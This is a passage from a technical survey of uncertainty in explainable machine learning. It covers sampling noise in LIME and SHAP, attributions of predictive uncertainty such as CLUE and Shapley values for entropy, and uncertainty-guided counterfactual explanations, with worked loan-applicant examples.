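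More sampling reduces the noise, but halving the standard deviation takes four times as many samples. One experiment by Hwang and colleagues, with 9,000 cases and 100 background records, took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor. A common shortcut replaces the background with a few typical records found by grouping similar ones. This made repeated runs more consistent, but the results could be far from those calculated with all the training data. The shortcut changes the quantity that SHAP estimates, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the results are accurate.

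### Bayesian intervals for a fixed model

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, put intervals on LIME and SHAP attributions without running the explainer many times. They fit the linear model by Bayesian regression. They model the black-box prediction for each altered copy of the input as the linear model's prediction plus an error, which may be larger for copies further from the original. The posterior for the linear model's coefficients is centred on the ordinary LIME or SHAP attributions, and its spread shows how uncertain they are.

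The variance of a LIME coefficient is roughly 4*s*²/(*wN*), where *N* is the number of copies, *w* is their average weight and *s*² is the weighted average squared error of the linear model. Suppose *s*² is 0.02 and *w* is 0.5, and two features have coefficients of 0.15 and 0.10. With 100 copies, the 95% interval is about ±0.08, so the intervals overlap widely and either feature could be more important. With 2,000 copies, it is about ±0.02, and the ranking is clear. Slack and colleagues rearrange the formula to estimate how many more copies a user needs for a chosen precision. For images of the digit 4, the estimate ranged from 200 to 20,000, so a fixed number of copies would be too large for some images and far too small for others.

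As *N* grows, the interval shrinks to nothing, but the linear model may still be a poor description of the original. Suppose a model's output is *x*² and LIME explains it at *x* = 0 with copies spread evenly on both sides. The best straight line is flat, so with enough copies LIME reports a coefficient of 0 ± 0 for the only feature the model uses. Slack and colleagues also report the uncertainty of the error term, which does not disappear in such a case. An applicant who saw only the coefficient's interval would miss this second uncertainty. To check their intervals, Slack and colleagues treated the same explainer's result with 10,000 copies as the true answer. This is a reasonable test for sampling noise, but it cannot detect that a straight line was the wrong kind of description.

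BayLIME, the method of Zhao and colleagues, adds prior knowledge about the explanation, for example from similar cases or from another explainer. In the simplest case, its result is a weighted average:

coefficient = (*λ* × prior estimate + *m* × LIME estimate)/(*λ* + *m*)

Here *λ* is the number of copies the prior knowledge is worth, and *m* is the effective number of new copies. Suppose two LIME runs give 0.5 and 0.1, the prior estimate is 0.2, *λ* is 300 and *m* is 100. BayLIME then gives 0.275 and 0.175, which reduces the gap between the runs from 0.4 to 0.1. But if the true coefficient is 0.3, both results are too low. A program that ignored the model and always returned the prior estimate would be perfectly consistent. Zhao and colleagues report that BayLIME's explanations also matched the model's behaviour better than LIME's in their experiments, so good prior knowledge can help.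 However, Slack and colleagues found that strong priors made their intervals unreliable.

Researchers do not agree on what to call the uncertainty that comes from LIME's random copies. In *Concerning Uncertainty*, a survey of 46 papers, Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2026) classified the uncertainty in BayLIME as epistemic but the uncertainty in Slack and colleagues' paper as "unclear or unspecified", although both papers deal with this sampling noise. The noise resembles epistemic uncertainty because it can be reduced, but reducing it takes more computation, such as drawing more than 100 copies, rather than records of more borrowers.

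### Disagreement that more computation does not remove

Explainers can also disagree when sampling noise is negligible. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of practitioners said they had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. In 86% of answers to the paper's online study, participants either settled such conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

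Many of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different quantities, as LIME's average slope and SHAP's share of a prediction do. A single method can also measure different quantities under different settings. LIME's user has to choose how quickly the weight of a copy falls with its distance from the original. Suppose the model's output is *x*³ − *x* and the case is at *x* = 0. LIME's coefficient is −0.88 if the weighted copies have a standard deviation of 0.2, and +2 if the standard deviation is 1. Both figures are exact with unlimited copies. They differ in sign because, as *x* increases, the output falls near *x* = 0 but rises further away.

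SHAP can fill in unknown features in different ways, and *GRANITE* (2026) shows that this choice can change the attributions of correlated features even if the model does not combine them in any way. Suppose a model's score is a person's income, measured in standard deviations from the average. An applicant's income and spending are both at 2, and the correlation between the two features is 0.9. If SHAP fills in an unknown income from the records of all applicants, income gets an attribution of 2 and spending gets 0. If it uses only applicants who spend as much as she does, knowing her spending raises the expected score to 1.8. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the features can be revealed, so spending then gets 0.9 and income 1.1. The attributions of 2 and 0 are better for finding out which features the model uses, while those of 1.1 and 0.9 show how much each feature helps someone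 predict the score.

A bank that ran both versions could not sensibly report spending as "0.45 ± 0.45", because the two numbers are answers to different questions and there is no probability that one question is the true one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a series of checks before treating a disagreement between methods as real. The methods should explain the same output with the same features, fill in unknown features in the same way, and use the same baseline. The user should then measure each method's sampling error against a much longer run. Only disagreement that remains after these checks is substantive. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that two explainers can also agree and both be wrong.

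### Separating the two sources

For a single explainer with fixed settings, the variation in an attribution has two sources: the choice of model and the explainer's random sampling. Chen and colleagues separate them with the law of total variance. If *R* is the attribution and *f* the model, then

Var(*R*) = Var(E[*R* | *f*]) + E[Var(*R* | *f*)]

E[*R* | *f*] is the explainer's average attribution for one model *f* over infinitely many runs. The first term is the variance of these averages across models, and the second is the average variance across runs on the same model.

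Suppose two models are equally likely. A feature's average attribution is +4 under one and −4 under the other, and the explainer's sampling variance is 1 for both. The mean attribution across the models is 0, so the variance between models is (4² + 4²)/2 = 16, and adding the sampling variance gives a total variance of 17. The table compares this feature with one that neither model uses.

| Average attributions in the two models | Mean | Variance between models | Sampling variance | Total |
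|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +4 and −4 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 17 |

A bar chart of mean attributions would show no bar for either feature. Anyone who saw only that chart would conclude that both are irrelevant, although the second feature matters a great deal in each model and the models disagree only about its direction. An interval would not help much. If the sampling noise is bell-shaped, 90% of the second feature's attributions are between about −5.3 and +5.3. That range includes 0, but only about one run in 740 would give an attribution between −1 and +1. A plot of all these attributions would show two separate clusters.

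Taking absolute values does not solve the problem either. Both averages would become 4, so the feature would correctly seem important, but the disagreement about its direction would disappear. Chen and colleagues convert signed attributions to absolute values before scoring them, which suits locating a fault, but an applicant needs to know whether a feature helped or harmed her.

The 0 is correct only when the bank makes its decisions by averaging the two models' predictions. Shaikhina and colleagues prove that the Shapley value for an averaged ensemble equals the average of its members' Shapley values. The feature's effects in the two models then cancel, and it contributes nothing to the decision. The 0 would still be misleading as a description of either model or of how the feature affects repayment. For other explainers, including LIME and Grad-CAM, the average of the explanations generally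 differs from the explanation of the average prediction, so a bank would have to specify which it is reporting.

More runs of the explainer can remove at most 1 of the 17 units of variance. If the bank averages *k* runs for each model, the total falls to 16 + 1/*k*, which is 16.25 with 4 runs and 16.01 with 100. Sampling more models from the same posterior would measure the other 16 units more accurately but would not reduce them. The bank needs evidence that favours one model over the other to do that, such as data on more borrowers whose outcomes depend on the feature.

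To measure each part, the bank has to run the explainer several times on each model. Chen and colleagues ran LIME only once per model, so their results give the total but not the size of each part. If the bank averaged ten runs for each model, the variance between those averages would be about 16.1 in this example, which includes a tenth of the sampling variance. The bank can estimate the sampling variance from the differences between runs on the same model and subtract that tenth.

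Hwang and colleagues made a similar comparison on real data by changing either the training seed or the seed for the explainer's background sample. They measured distances between explanations, which do not add up as variances do, and they could not fully control SHAP's other random choices. On datasets with 392 and 988 records, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did, but on datasets with about 45,000 records, rerunning changed them more. This is plausibly because more data determined the model more precisely, while the background sample stayed at 100 records. A small lender may therefore need data on more borrowers to get stable explanations, while a large one may only need to run the explainer for longer.

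## Explaining why a prediction is uncertain

When a model's prediction of whether a loan applicant will repay is uncertain, the bank may want to know which part of her application makes it uncertain. An uncertainty attribution answers this by giving each feature a number for its contribution to the uncertainty, whereas an ordinary feature attribution measures only contributions to the prediction.

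*Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017) presents an early method for measuring how much the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty each change when a feature changes slightly. A strong effect on aleatoric uncertainty suggests that the feature interacts with a variable missing from the data. If a feature strongly affects epistemic uncertainty, that is a reason to monitor it and keep it within the range where the model is confident.

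### Counterfactuals that make the model sure

CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations) looks for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model certain. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, introduced it because simpler searches fail on images. Changing the pixels in whatever direction lowers the uncertainty fastest can produce what looks like noise, although the model is now sure of its answer. CLUE avoids this with a second network, a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress inputs into short codes and rebuild them. The search then works as follows:

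1. Compress the uncertain input into a code.
2. Rebuild an input from the code and calculate the model's uncertainty about it.
3. Add a penalty for the distance between the rebuilt input and the original.
4. Adjust the code to lower this total, and return to step 2, up to 35 times.
5. Show the user which features changed.

For an unclear handwritten digit, CLUE may produce the same digit with its lower part corrected. It can explain total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, as long as the program can calculate how the chosen measure changes with the input.

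Antorán and colleagues compared CLUE with a simple gradient step and with a method that replaces selected features. They used artificial data so they could check whether a change reduced the true uncertainty as well as the model's estimate of it. CLUE beat both other methods at balancing lower uncertainty against closeness to the original in only four of ten comparisons. Three of those four were on the two datasets with the most features.

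The user study gave a clearer result. Forty graduate students in machine learning each saw an example that made a model uncertain and a similar one that did not, then predicted whether the model would be certain about a third. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE produced the certain example, 62% when other people chose it, 62% when it was picked at random and 53% when it came from the gradient step. Guessing would have given 50%. The students learned something about the model's uncertainty, but the study did not test whether this leads to better decisions.

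The explanation also depends on the autoencoder. When Antorán and colleagues used a weak autoencoder on images of digits, compressing and rebuilding an image was enough to make the model much more certain. The explanations then highlighted details that the autoencoder could not reproduce, whether or not those details had caused the uncertainty. Even a good counterfactual describes a different case from the original. If CLUE turns a self-employed applicant into an employee, the bank learns what made the model unsure but still has to decide about the self-employed applicant.

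### Shapley values for variance and entropy

SHAP's rule for dividing a prediction among features can also divide any other number, including the model's uncertainty. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) applies the rule to entropy. The calculation is easier to follow with variance.

Suppose a model predicts an applicant's income for the coming year. On average, people earn what they earned last year, whether or not they are self-employed. But actual incomes vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of £2,000 for employees and £12,000 for the self-employed. Half of all applicants are self-employed, and the average income in both groups is £28,000. Measured in thousands of pounds, the variance is 2² = 4 for employees and 12² = 144 for the self-employed, which averages 74. A self-employed applicant who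 earned £30,000 last year gets these attributions:

| Feature | Contribution to the prediction | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's income | +2 | 0 |
| Self-employment | 0 | +70 |

An explanation of the prediction would leave out self-employment, although it is the only reason this prediction is less certain than most. Self-employment adds 1.3 bits of entropy if the outcomes are bell-shaped, and this added uncertainty is aleatoric. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks through Input Uncertainties* (2018) argues that a feature like this, with little influence on the prediction, can be more worrying than an influential one. Attributions for a prediction and for its uncertainty can also agree. In *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026), which studies a network that corrects gyroscope readings, the same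 measurements drove both the correction and its estimated variance.

The zero for last year's income depends on how the program handles unknown features. In the table, it averages the model's final uncertainty over their possible values, as Watson and colleagues did in their experiments. It could instead calculate how uncertain someone who knew only some of the features would be. If last year's incomes have a standard deviation of £10,000, the variance for someone who knew neither feature would be 74 + 100 = 174. Last year's income then gets −100, because knowing it greatly narrows the range, while self-employment still gets +70. The method used in the table shows what makes this prediction less certain than a typical one, whereas the alternative shows how much each piece of information helps.

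Watson and colleagues can explain an ensemble's total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty by attributing the corresponding part of its entropy to the input features. A feature's attribution for total uncertainty is the sum of its attributions for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The total could therefore be zero when the two attributions are +0.3 and −0.3 bits, which is a good reason to report both.

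In a simulation with ten features, five affected only the outcome's average and the other five only its variance. With 2,000 training cases, the attributions for the prediction and for the variance each clustered around zero for the five features that had no effect on that quantity. Watson and colleagues also added noise to one feature in each of four real datasets, and that feature's attributions became large. Some were negative, which means a noisy value can also make a model more certain.

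*Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) notes that gradient methods are also easy to adapt to explain entropy. Like the Shapley version, the adapted methods keep the choices and errors of the original explainer.

### Pairs of features

Sometimes a prediction's uncertainty comes from a combination of features rather than a single one. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) explains the variance of an ensemble's predictions and attributes part of it to pairs of features. This variance measures how much the ensemble's models disagree, so it is epistemic uncertainty, although the paper uses the broader term "predictive uncertainty".

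If income and savings nearly always rose together in a bank's training data, the data cannot show which matters more, and two different models can fit equally well. One calculates the score as 3 × income + 1 × savings, the other as 1 × income + 3 × savings, with both features measured in standard deviations from the average. The table compares an applicant who is above average on both with one who has a high income but low savings.

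| | Income +1, savings +1 | Income +1, savings −1 |
|---|---|---|
| The two models' scores | 4 and 4 | 2 and −2 |
| Variance from income alone | 1 | 1 |
| Variance from savings alone | 1 | 1 |
| Variance from the pair | −2 | +2 |
| Total variance | 0 | 4 |

Each model's score is the sum of its attributions, so the variance of the scores is the sum of all the entries in the attributions' covariance matrix. The diagonal entries belong to single features and the off-diagonal entries to pairs. Income and savings interact in the uncertainty, though not in either model, because the models disagree about applicants for whom the two features diverge.

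The same covariance matrix describes the uncertainty of an explanation, and an explanation can be uncertain even when the prediction is certain. The models' explanations for the first applicant differ, but their scores are exactly the same. Variation between explanations therefore does not by itself show what makes a prediction uncertain.

A model with 57 features has 1,596 pairs, too many for most people to read, so Bley and colleagues offer two summaries. One keeps only the diagonal, which gives each applicant 1 for income and 1 for savings, even though one prediction is certain and the other is not. The other divides each pair's contribution equally between its two features, which gives the first applicant 0 and 0 and the second 2 and 2. These values add up to the correct totals but no longer show that the combination is the problem.

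### Whether added uncertainty reaches the right feature

Researchers have tested uncertainty attributions in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu et al., 2026) therefore proposes a common set of eight measures. It adapts most of them from tests of ordinary explanations, such as whether repeated runs agree. It also adds a property called conveyance, which requires a feature's attribution to rise when that feature becomes a source of uncertainty.

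They tested it on networks that predict wine quality from 11 features and recognise handwritten digits. To get an ensemble from one network, they randomly switched off some of its units (dropout) or connections (dropconnect) each time it made a prediction. They then explained every prediction and used the diagonal summary of Bley and colleagues' method. For each dataset, they evaluated 100 cases from each of five test sets.

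One measure of conveyance, relative rank improvement, changes a single feature to four standard deviations above its training average. The score is the feature's old rank minus its new rank, divided by the old rank. A rise from fifth to first place scores 0.8. The scale is lopsided, since a rise from eleventh to first scores only 0.91 but the opposite fall scores −10. The formula gives three reference points for an average over all 11 features, which make the wine results easier to interpret:

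| Method or reference point | Average score |
|---|---|
| Altered feature always ranked first | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| SHAP, calculated by sampling | −0.50 |
| Features ranked at random | −0.65 |
| LIME | −2.01 |
| Altered feature always ranked last | −2.02 |

The top three methods, which all work backwards through the network, ranked the altered feature first almost every time. SHAP did little better than chance, and its rankings hardly agreed between repeated runs. One reason is that Bley and colleagues' method needs noise-free attributions, because it would count random noise as disagreement between models. LIME ranked the altered feature last almost every time. Noise alone would be more likely to give random ranks, so something else probably went wrong.

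Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of 25 patches in each digit image, and every method scored between −0.14 and −0.44. They are unsure whether the attributions or the test is at fault. Random ranking scores even lower when there are more features, so these negative results do not show that the methods did worse than chance. The test also assumes that the alteration makes the model less certain. If it does not, an accurate attribution should not change.

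A second measure of conveyance compares the attributions with those predicted by the propagation formula **JΣJ**ᵀ. With dropconnect, several methods matched the formula almost perfectly. But dropconnect affected only the last layer, so this was the same kind of easy test that the formula had passed in Chiaburu and colleagues' experiments. The two measures had a correlation close to zero, so a method's success on one is little evidence of success on the other. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the measures capture different aspects of conveyance.

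One way to test whether an explanation of uncertainty is correct is to remove the features with the highest attributions and check whether the uncertainty falls. But removing them can produce an input unlike any in the training data, and so create new uncertainty.

### Explanations that guarantee a minimum confidence

A logical explanation lists features whose values guarantee the model's decision, whatever values the other features take. The list is minimal, so dropping any feature would break the guarantee. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) shows that such a list can cover both confident and very uncertain predictions. In US census data, a model made one prediction with 98% confidence, and the values of five features were enough to guarantee the predicted class. But another person with the same five values could get that class with only 51% confidence.

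Their method lets the user set a minimum confidence. A program starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time. After each removal, it uses an optimisation procedure to find the lowest confidence the model could give to any input that matches the remaining features. If this is below the minimum, the program puts the feature back. For the person in the census data, the program produced a list of six features that guaranteed 89% confidence. Compared with the old list, it left out occupation and age and added three other features.

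Chagas and colleagues explained 100 cases from each class in four datasets, using models made of many decision trees. For one class in a collection of emails with 57 features, the average guarantee rose from 52% to 89%, while the average list grew from 13 to 19 features. In 1% to 34% of cases, depending on the dataset and class, they could improve the guarantee without lengthening the list.

These lists show what is enough to make the model confident, which does not quite explain why it is unsure. Confidence here is the probability calculated by a single model, so it does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty or include disagreement with other models. A model that is wrongly sure about an applicant on £130,000 would produce an equally firm guarantee. The guarantee can also be too cautious, because the weakest case the program finds may be a combination of features that no real person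 has.

### Unfamiliar inputs in medicine

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, designed an uncertainty estimate, egRUE, that is a sum of contributions from the features. One part of their network compresses a patient's record and another uses the result to make a diagnosis. They add a decoder that tries to rebuild the record from the compressed version. If it rebuilds a record badly, the patient is probably unlike those in the training data. Each feature's contribution is

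|recorded value − rebuilt value| × the feature's share of the attributions for the diagnosis

The method does not separate the kinds of uncertainty, but it mainly detects unfamiliar patients, so it is closest to measuring epistemic uncertainty. If half of a large group of similar patients have a disease, the decoder may rebuild their records perfectly, in which case egRUE will be low even though each diagnosis is no better than chance. A feature that does not affect the prediction always gets a score of zero. In the income example, this rule would hide self-employment, the only feature that explains the uncertainty, although Wang and colleagues present the rule as an advantage.

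On data about lung cancer, colorectal cancer, retinal scans and blood cells, egRUE was at least as good as every alternative at spotting wrong predictions. Its lead over simple entropy was small or absent for the two cancers. Its correlation with the size of the error was 0.69 for lung cancer, against 0.68 for entropy, and 0.60 for colorectal cancer, against 0.70 for entropy. The paper also proves that the prediction error is between two fixed multiples of the uncertainty, but only for networks with linear, invertible layers. This would imply that a perfectly rebuilt record always gets a perfect prediction, which is impossible when patients with identical records have different outcomes.

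In one example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old smoker. The prediction's uncertainty was 0.916, and smoking contributed 0.48 of it. An oncologist concluded that the model needed data on how much he smoked, not just whether he did. This suggestion is useful, but it came from the oncologist's knowledge. The 0.48 means only that smoking was important to the prediction and that the decoder reconstructed the smoking feature poorly.

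Wang and colleagues also showed nine images of blood cells to five medical experts. The model was right with low uncertainty for three images, wrong with high uncertainty for three, and wrong with low uncertainty for three. The experts first saw each prediction with its uncertainty score, and agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 answers. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that scores alone do not prevent overreliance, but half of those 30 answers were about images with a misleadingly low uncertainty score.

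The experts then saw which parts of the image had contributed to the uncertainty. Their confidence tended to rise when the model was right and to fall when it was wrong and uncertain. When the model was wrong with low uncertainty, the results were mixed, and confidence in the wrong prediction rose in four answers. The experts explained that the highlighted regions matched their own sources of doubt. An uncertainty explanation that seems sensible can therefore make a wrong prediction more convincing. The study had five participants and no comparison group that saw a different explanation, so it cannot show how common either effect is.

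### Missing uncertainty and missing data

An uncertainty attribution cannot make up for a poor uncertainty estimate. If every model in an ensemble extends the same straight line to an income of £130,000, their attributions are identical and every entry in the covariance matrix is zero. CLUE would also have nothing to change, since the estimated uncertainty is already low. Errors in separating the two kinds of uncertainty also carry over to the attribution. A bank that mistakes aleatoric uncertainty for epistemic may collect thousands of extra records when it needed to ask applicants one more question.

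Even with a good estimate, neither the name of a feature nor a single figure for epistemic uncertainty shows which training data were lacking. For the applicant with a high income and low savings, for example, the bank may have plenty of data on each feature but none on applicants with both.

Zhu and colleagues used the training data to find out why a prediction was uncertain. They took the most uncertain prediction in a dataset on types of glass and found the two features that mattered most to it, barium content and refractive index. When they plotted the training data on those features, the sample turned out to be an outlier. The attribution helped them choose what to plot, but they needed the plot to see that the training data lacked similar samples.

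*A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty* (Houston and Cosma, 2023) instead uses the training data to describe each case with seven measures, one of which is how mixed the outcomes of its nearest neighbours are. A bank could use such measures to report that an applicant's most similar past borrowers were evenly split between repaying and defaulting, or that it had never lent to anyone like her. Such reasons are easier to act on than a list of features. But the measures do not depend on the bank's model, so they show that a case looks difficult but not whether the bank's model is unsure about it. Houston and Cosma note that a model may accurately predict an outlier that lies far from the opposing class.

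## Using the type of uncertainty to build, choose or withhold an explanation

An uncertainty estimate can help a bank decide what to tell a loan applicant. It can guide the search for a counterfactual towards a record that would reliably get her the loan. It can also indicate whether a counterfactual or a feature attribution suits her case better, or whether any explanation would be too unreliable to give.

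### Uncertainty at the end point of a counterfactual

Because the basic search for a counterfactual often produces an unrealistic record, researchers have added further requirements, which they usually define by distances between records. Sokol and colleagues define five of them by uncertainty instead:

| Requirement | Meaning for a loan applicant | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | A real person could have the changed record | Low epistemic uncertainty at that record |
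| Connectedness | Similar records that the model accepts surround it | Low average epistemic uncertainty around it |
| Discriminativeness | It clearly belongs with the accepted applicants | Low aleatoric uncertainty at that record |
| Robustness | It still works after the bank retrains the model | Low average total uncertainty around it |
| Feasibility | Realistic steps lead to it | Low average epistemic uncertainty around each step |

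*Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut, Key and colleagues, 2021) had already linked realistic counterfactuals to low epistemic uncertainty and unambiguous ones to low aleatoric uncertainty. Its method uses the classifier's own uncertainty, so it does not need a second network to assess realism.

The earlier logistic regression, trained on borrowers who earned at most £60,000, shows why both kinds matter. If the bank narrowly refuses an applicant on £30,000, it could suggest any of these incomes:

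| Suggested income | Predicted chance of repaying | Aleatoric uncertainty | Similar borrowers in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over £30,000 | 50% | 1 bit | Yes |
| £52,000 | 90% | 0.47 bits | Yes |
| £76,000 | 99% | 0.08 bits | No |

The basic search would choose the first, where a tiny change to the model could turn her acceptance back into a refusal. A search that only minimised aleatoric uncertainty would go past £76,000, where the bank has never lent to anyone. Also requiring low epistemic uncertainty keeps the suggestion within the range of the data, provided the bank's uncertainty estimate rises outside that range.

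Counterfactuals need to be robust because banks retrain their models. *The Impact of Machine Learning Uncertainty on the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Christodoulou and Sun, 2026) found that counterfactuals are highly sensitive to model uncertainty, and that even a small loss of accuracy can change them greatly. Low uncertainty around the end point also helps someone who follows the advice imprecisely, for example by saving £13,500 instead of £14,000.

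Uncertainty cannot replace every requirement. Keeping the change small and altering few features still takes a measure of distance. Someone also has to specify which features a person can change, because uncertainty estimates do not rule out impossible changes, such as an applicant becoming younger.

### The search and its results

Sokol and colleagues turn these conditions into a search that starts from the real case:

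1. Sample points around the current candidate and calculate their epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with an ensemble.
2. Move the candidate a small step in the direction that raises the probability of the desired class and lowers the epistemic uncertainty of the sampled points.
3. Once that probability reaches 50%, also lower their aleatoric uncertainty.
4. Stop when the probability reaches a chosen target or the steps run out.

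The delay in step 3 makes sense because the candidate has to cross the decision boundary, where aleatoric uncertainty is usually highest. An earlier penalty could push the candidate back.

They tested two versions. One uses only uncertainty, and stays near the boundary by rewarding candidates that have at least one very ambiguous point nearby. The other replaces this reward with a penalty for distance from the original case. Both used ensembles of 20 neural networks on nine tabular datasets, from which Sokol and colleagues had removed all non-continuous features. The rivals were Growing Spheres, DICE, FACE and CLUE, although CLUE found counterfactuals for only one dataset in the main experiment. The results for diabetes data illustrate the general pattern:

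| Measure | Uncertainty only | Uncertainty and distance | DICE | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the desired class | 98% | 60% | 59% | 56% |
| Distance from the original case | 6.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Share of features changed | 99% | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| Distance from the nearest real case | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Discriminativeness (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
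| Instability (lower is better) | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Instability measures how far apart the counterfactuals for two similar cases are. Discriminativeness measures how well nearby real cases can be classified using only the original case and its counterfactual as examples.

Using uncertainty alone produced counterfactuals with a high predicted probability of the desired class, but they were unstable and far from the original instance. Taking distance into account as well corrected both faults but did not reduce the number of features changed. It also lowered the median probability of the desired class from 98% to 66% across the nine datasets, and from 99% to 51% on the Titanic passenger data. Sokol and colleagues reasonably describe the second version as highly competitive, but many of its counterfactuals lie close to the decision boundary, where aleatoric uncertainty is high, and the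 original aim was to avoid such points.

The version without distance also did badly on plausibility, which low epistemic uncertainty should have ensured. Plausibility was measured as the distance from the nearest real case, and Sokol and colleagues attribute the poor result to this measure because it penalises any method that does not minimise distance. That could explain a moderate gap, but on breast cancer data the distance was 780, compared with 0.8 for DICE. Features that hardly vary inflate the distance and may explain some of this gap, but the ensemble probably also gave low uncertainty to points far from any data.

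Testing each condition separately supports the same conclusion. Sokol and colleagues report that the conditions based on epistemic uncertainty did best on plausibility overall. But in their detailed results, compared with simply maximising the probability of the desired class, requiring low epistemic uncertainty at the end point brought it closer to real cases on only three of the nine datasets, while requiring low uncertainty around it did so on six.

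The method also depends on an ensemble whose members differ enough. The main experiment used DARE, which regularises the networks' weights to improve uncertainty estimates. With ordinary ensembles, estimated epistemic uncertainty was mostly close to zero, and the conditions gave almost identical results. On the Titanic data, for example, the distance from the nearest real case was 31.9 whether or not the search required low epistemic uncertainty.

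### A guarantee for the end point

Conformal prediction can control the end point without an ensemble. In *CONFEX*, Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) accept a counterfactual only if its prediction set contains only the desired outcome. But when they applied ordinary conformal prediction to an example with two features, the counterfactual landed in an area with no data. The method's guarantee requires exchangeability, which a search violates by picking whichever point meets the condition at the lowest cost.

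They judge each candidate only by past cases within a chosen distance of it. They then add one imaginary case, with an infinite strangeness score, to these neighbours. If the error rate is 5% and there are fewer than 19 neighbours, the imaginary case makes up more than 5% of the total, so the threshold becomes infinite and every outcome stays in the set. A candidate with so few neighbours therefore cannot qualify. A candidate whose neighbours had mixed outcomes is also likely to fail, because many of those neighbours have high strangeness scores, which raise the threshold.

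The resulting guarantee covers an average over the neighbourhood. Bilkhoo and colleagues point out that, with continuous features, an exact guarantee for every possible input is impossible without further assumptions about the data. The added condition can never make the change smaller, because every end point that satisfies it was already available to the basic search. An applicant who wants greater certainty may therefore need a larger increase in income or savings.

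### Choosing between kinds of explanation

Zhu and colleagues use uncertainty about the original case to decide what kind of explanation to give:

| Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty | What the person receives |
|---|---|---|
| High | High or low | No ordinary explanation, only a statement that the model lacks training for this case |
| Low | High | A counterfactual |
| Low | Low | A feature attribution |

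They reason that an explanation describes the model, and that the model summarizes the population well only where there are enough data. If the data are plentiful but the classes overlap, a small change to the input may alter the prediction. A feature attribution would then be unstable and might have to list many features, while a counterfactual should be close to the original input. Where the classes are well separated, an attribution can be short and stable.

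Zhu and colleagues tested this reasoning on ten tabular datasets with three main estimates of aleatoric uncertainty. They classified each case by its seven nearest neighbours in the training data. Its counterfactual was the nearest training case whose recorded class differed from the prediction. To measure the instability of SHAP, they made 30 slightly altered copies of each case and took the largest change in the attributions relative to the change in the input. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the datasets.

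| Source of the aleatoric estimate | Correlation with distance to the counterfactual | Correlation with instability of SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Seven nearest neighbours | −0.89 to −0.45 | −0.31 to 0.68 |
| Distances to the centre of each class | −0.73 to −0.04 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| Random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) | −0.69 to 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.56 |

The negative correlations in the middle column mean that counterfactuals tend to be closer when aleatoric uncertainty is higher. With the neighbour-based estimate, this is almost true by construction. If some of an applicant's seven nearest neighbours repaid and others defaulted, the estimate is high and her counterfactual is one of those seven. If all seven had the predicted outcome, the estimate is low and the counterfactual must be further away than any of them. The random forest provides a more independent test, and its correlation was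 weak for several datasets and positive for two. These correlations therefore add little to the fact that a case near the boundary has a close counterfactual.

A close counterfactual may also be useless. Suppose the model refuses an applicant because four of her seven neighbours defaulted, and the nearest one who repaid earned £200 more than she does. With £200 more, she would have nearly the same seven neighbours, and the model would probably refuse her again. The neighbour may have repaid by chance. Zhu and colleagues' method does not check for this, because it uses the neighbour's recorded outcome rather than the model's prediction for that neighbour.

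The evidence about SHAP is more informative, since the definitions don't require a positive correlation. With two of the estimates, the correlation was positive for all ten datasets. With the neighbour-based estimate, it was negative for three, but removing the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty usually raised the correlation. For a dataset on types of wine, it rose from −0.31 to 0.52. This supports considering epistemic uncertainty first. With the random forest, however, removing those cases lowered the correlation for five datasets and raised it for only four.

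These correlations do not show that people whose predictions have high aleatoric uncertainty are better off with a counterfactual. Zhu and colleagues measured how close the counterfactuals were and how stable the attributions were, and these two measures cannot be compared. Where classes overlap, a slight change in the input may change which case of another class is nearest. Zhu and colleagues also did not ask anyone which explanation was more useful.

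### The start and the end of a counterfactual

Zhu and colleagues recommend counterfactuals when the applicant's actual record has high aleatoric uncertainty. This is compatible with Sokol and colleagues' proposal, because they want low aleatoric uncertainty in the record she should aim for. The applicant on £30,000 has 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty, so she should get a counterfactual under Zhu and colleagues' rule. £52,000 is a better end point for it than £30,001 under Sokol and colleagues' conditions.

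The original argument for the rule was that a borderline applicant has a close counterfactual. Combining the proposals weakens that argument, because an increase of £22,000 is not close. The correlations in Zhu and colleagues' experiments concern the nearest case of another class, and may not hold for counterfactuals that must also be unambiguous. A bank that combined the two methods would have to retest whether counterfactuals suit borderline applicants better than attributions do.

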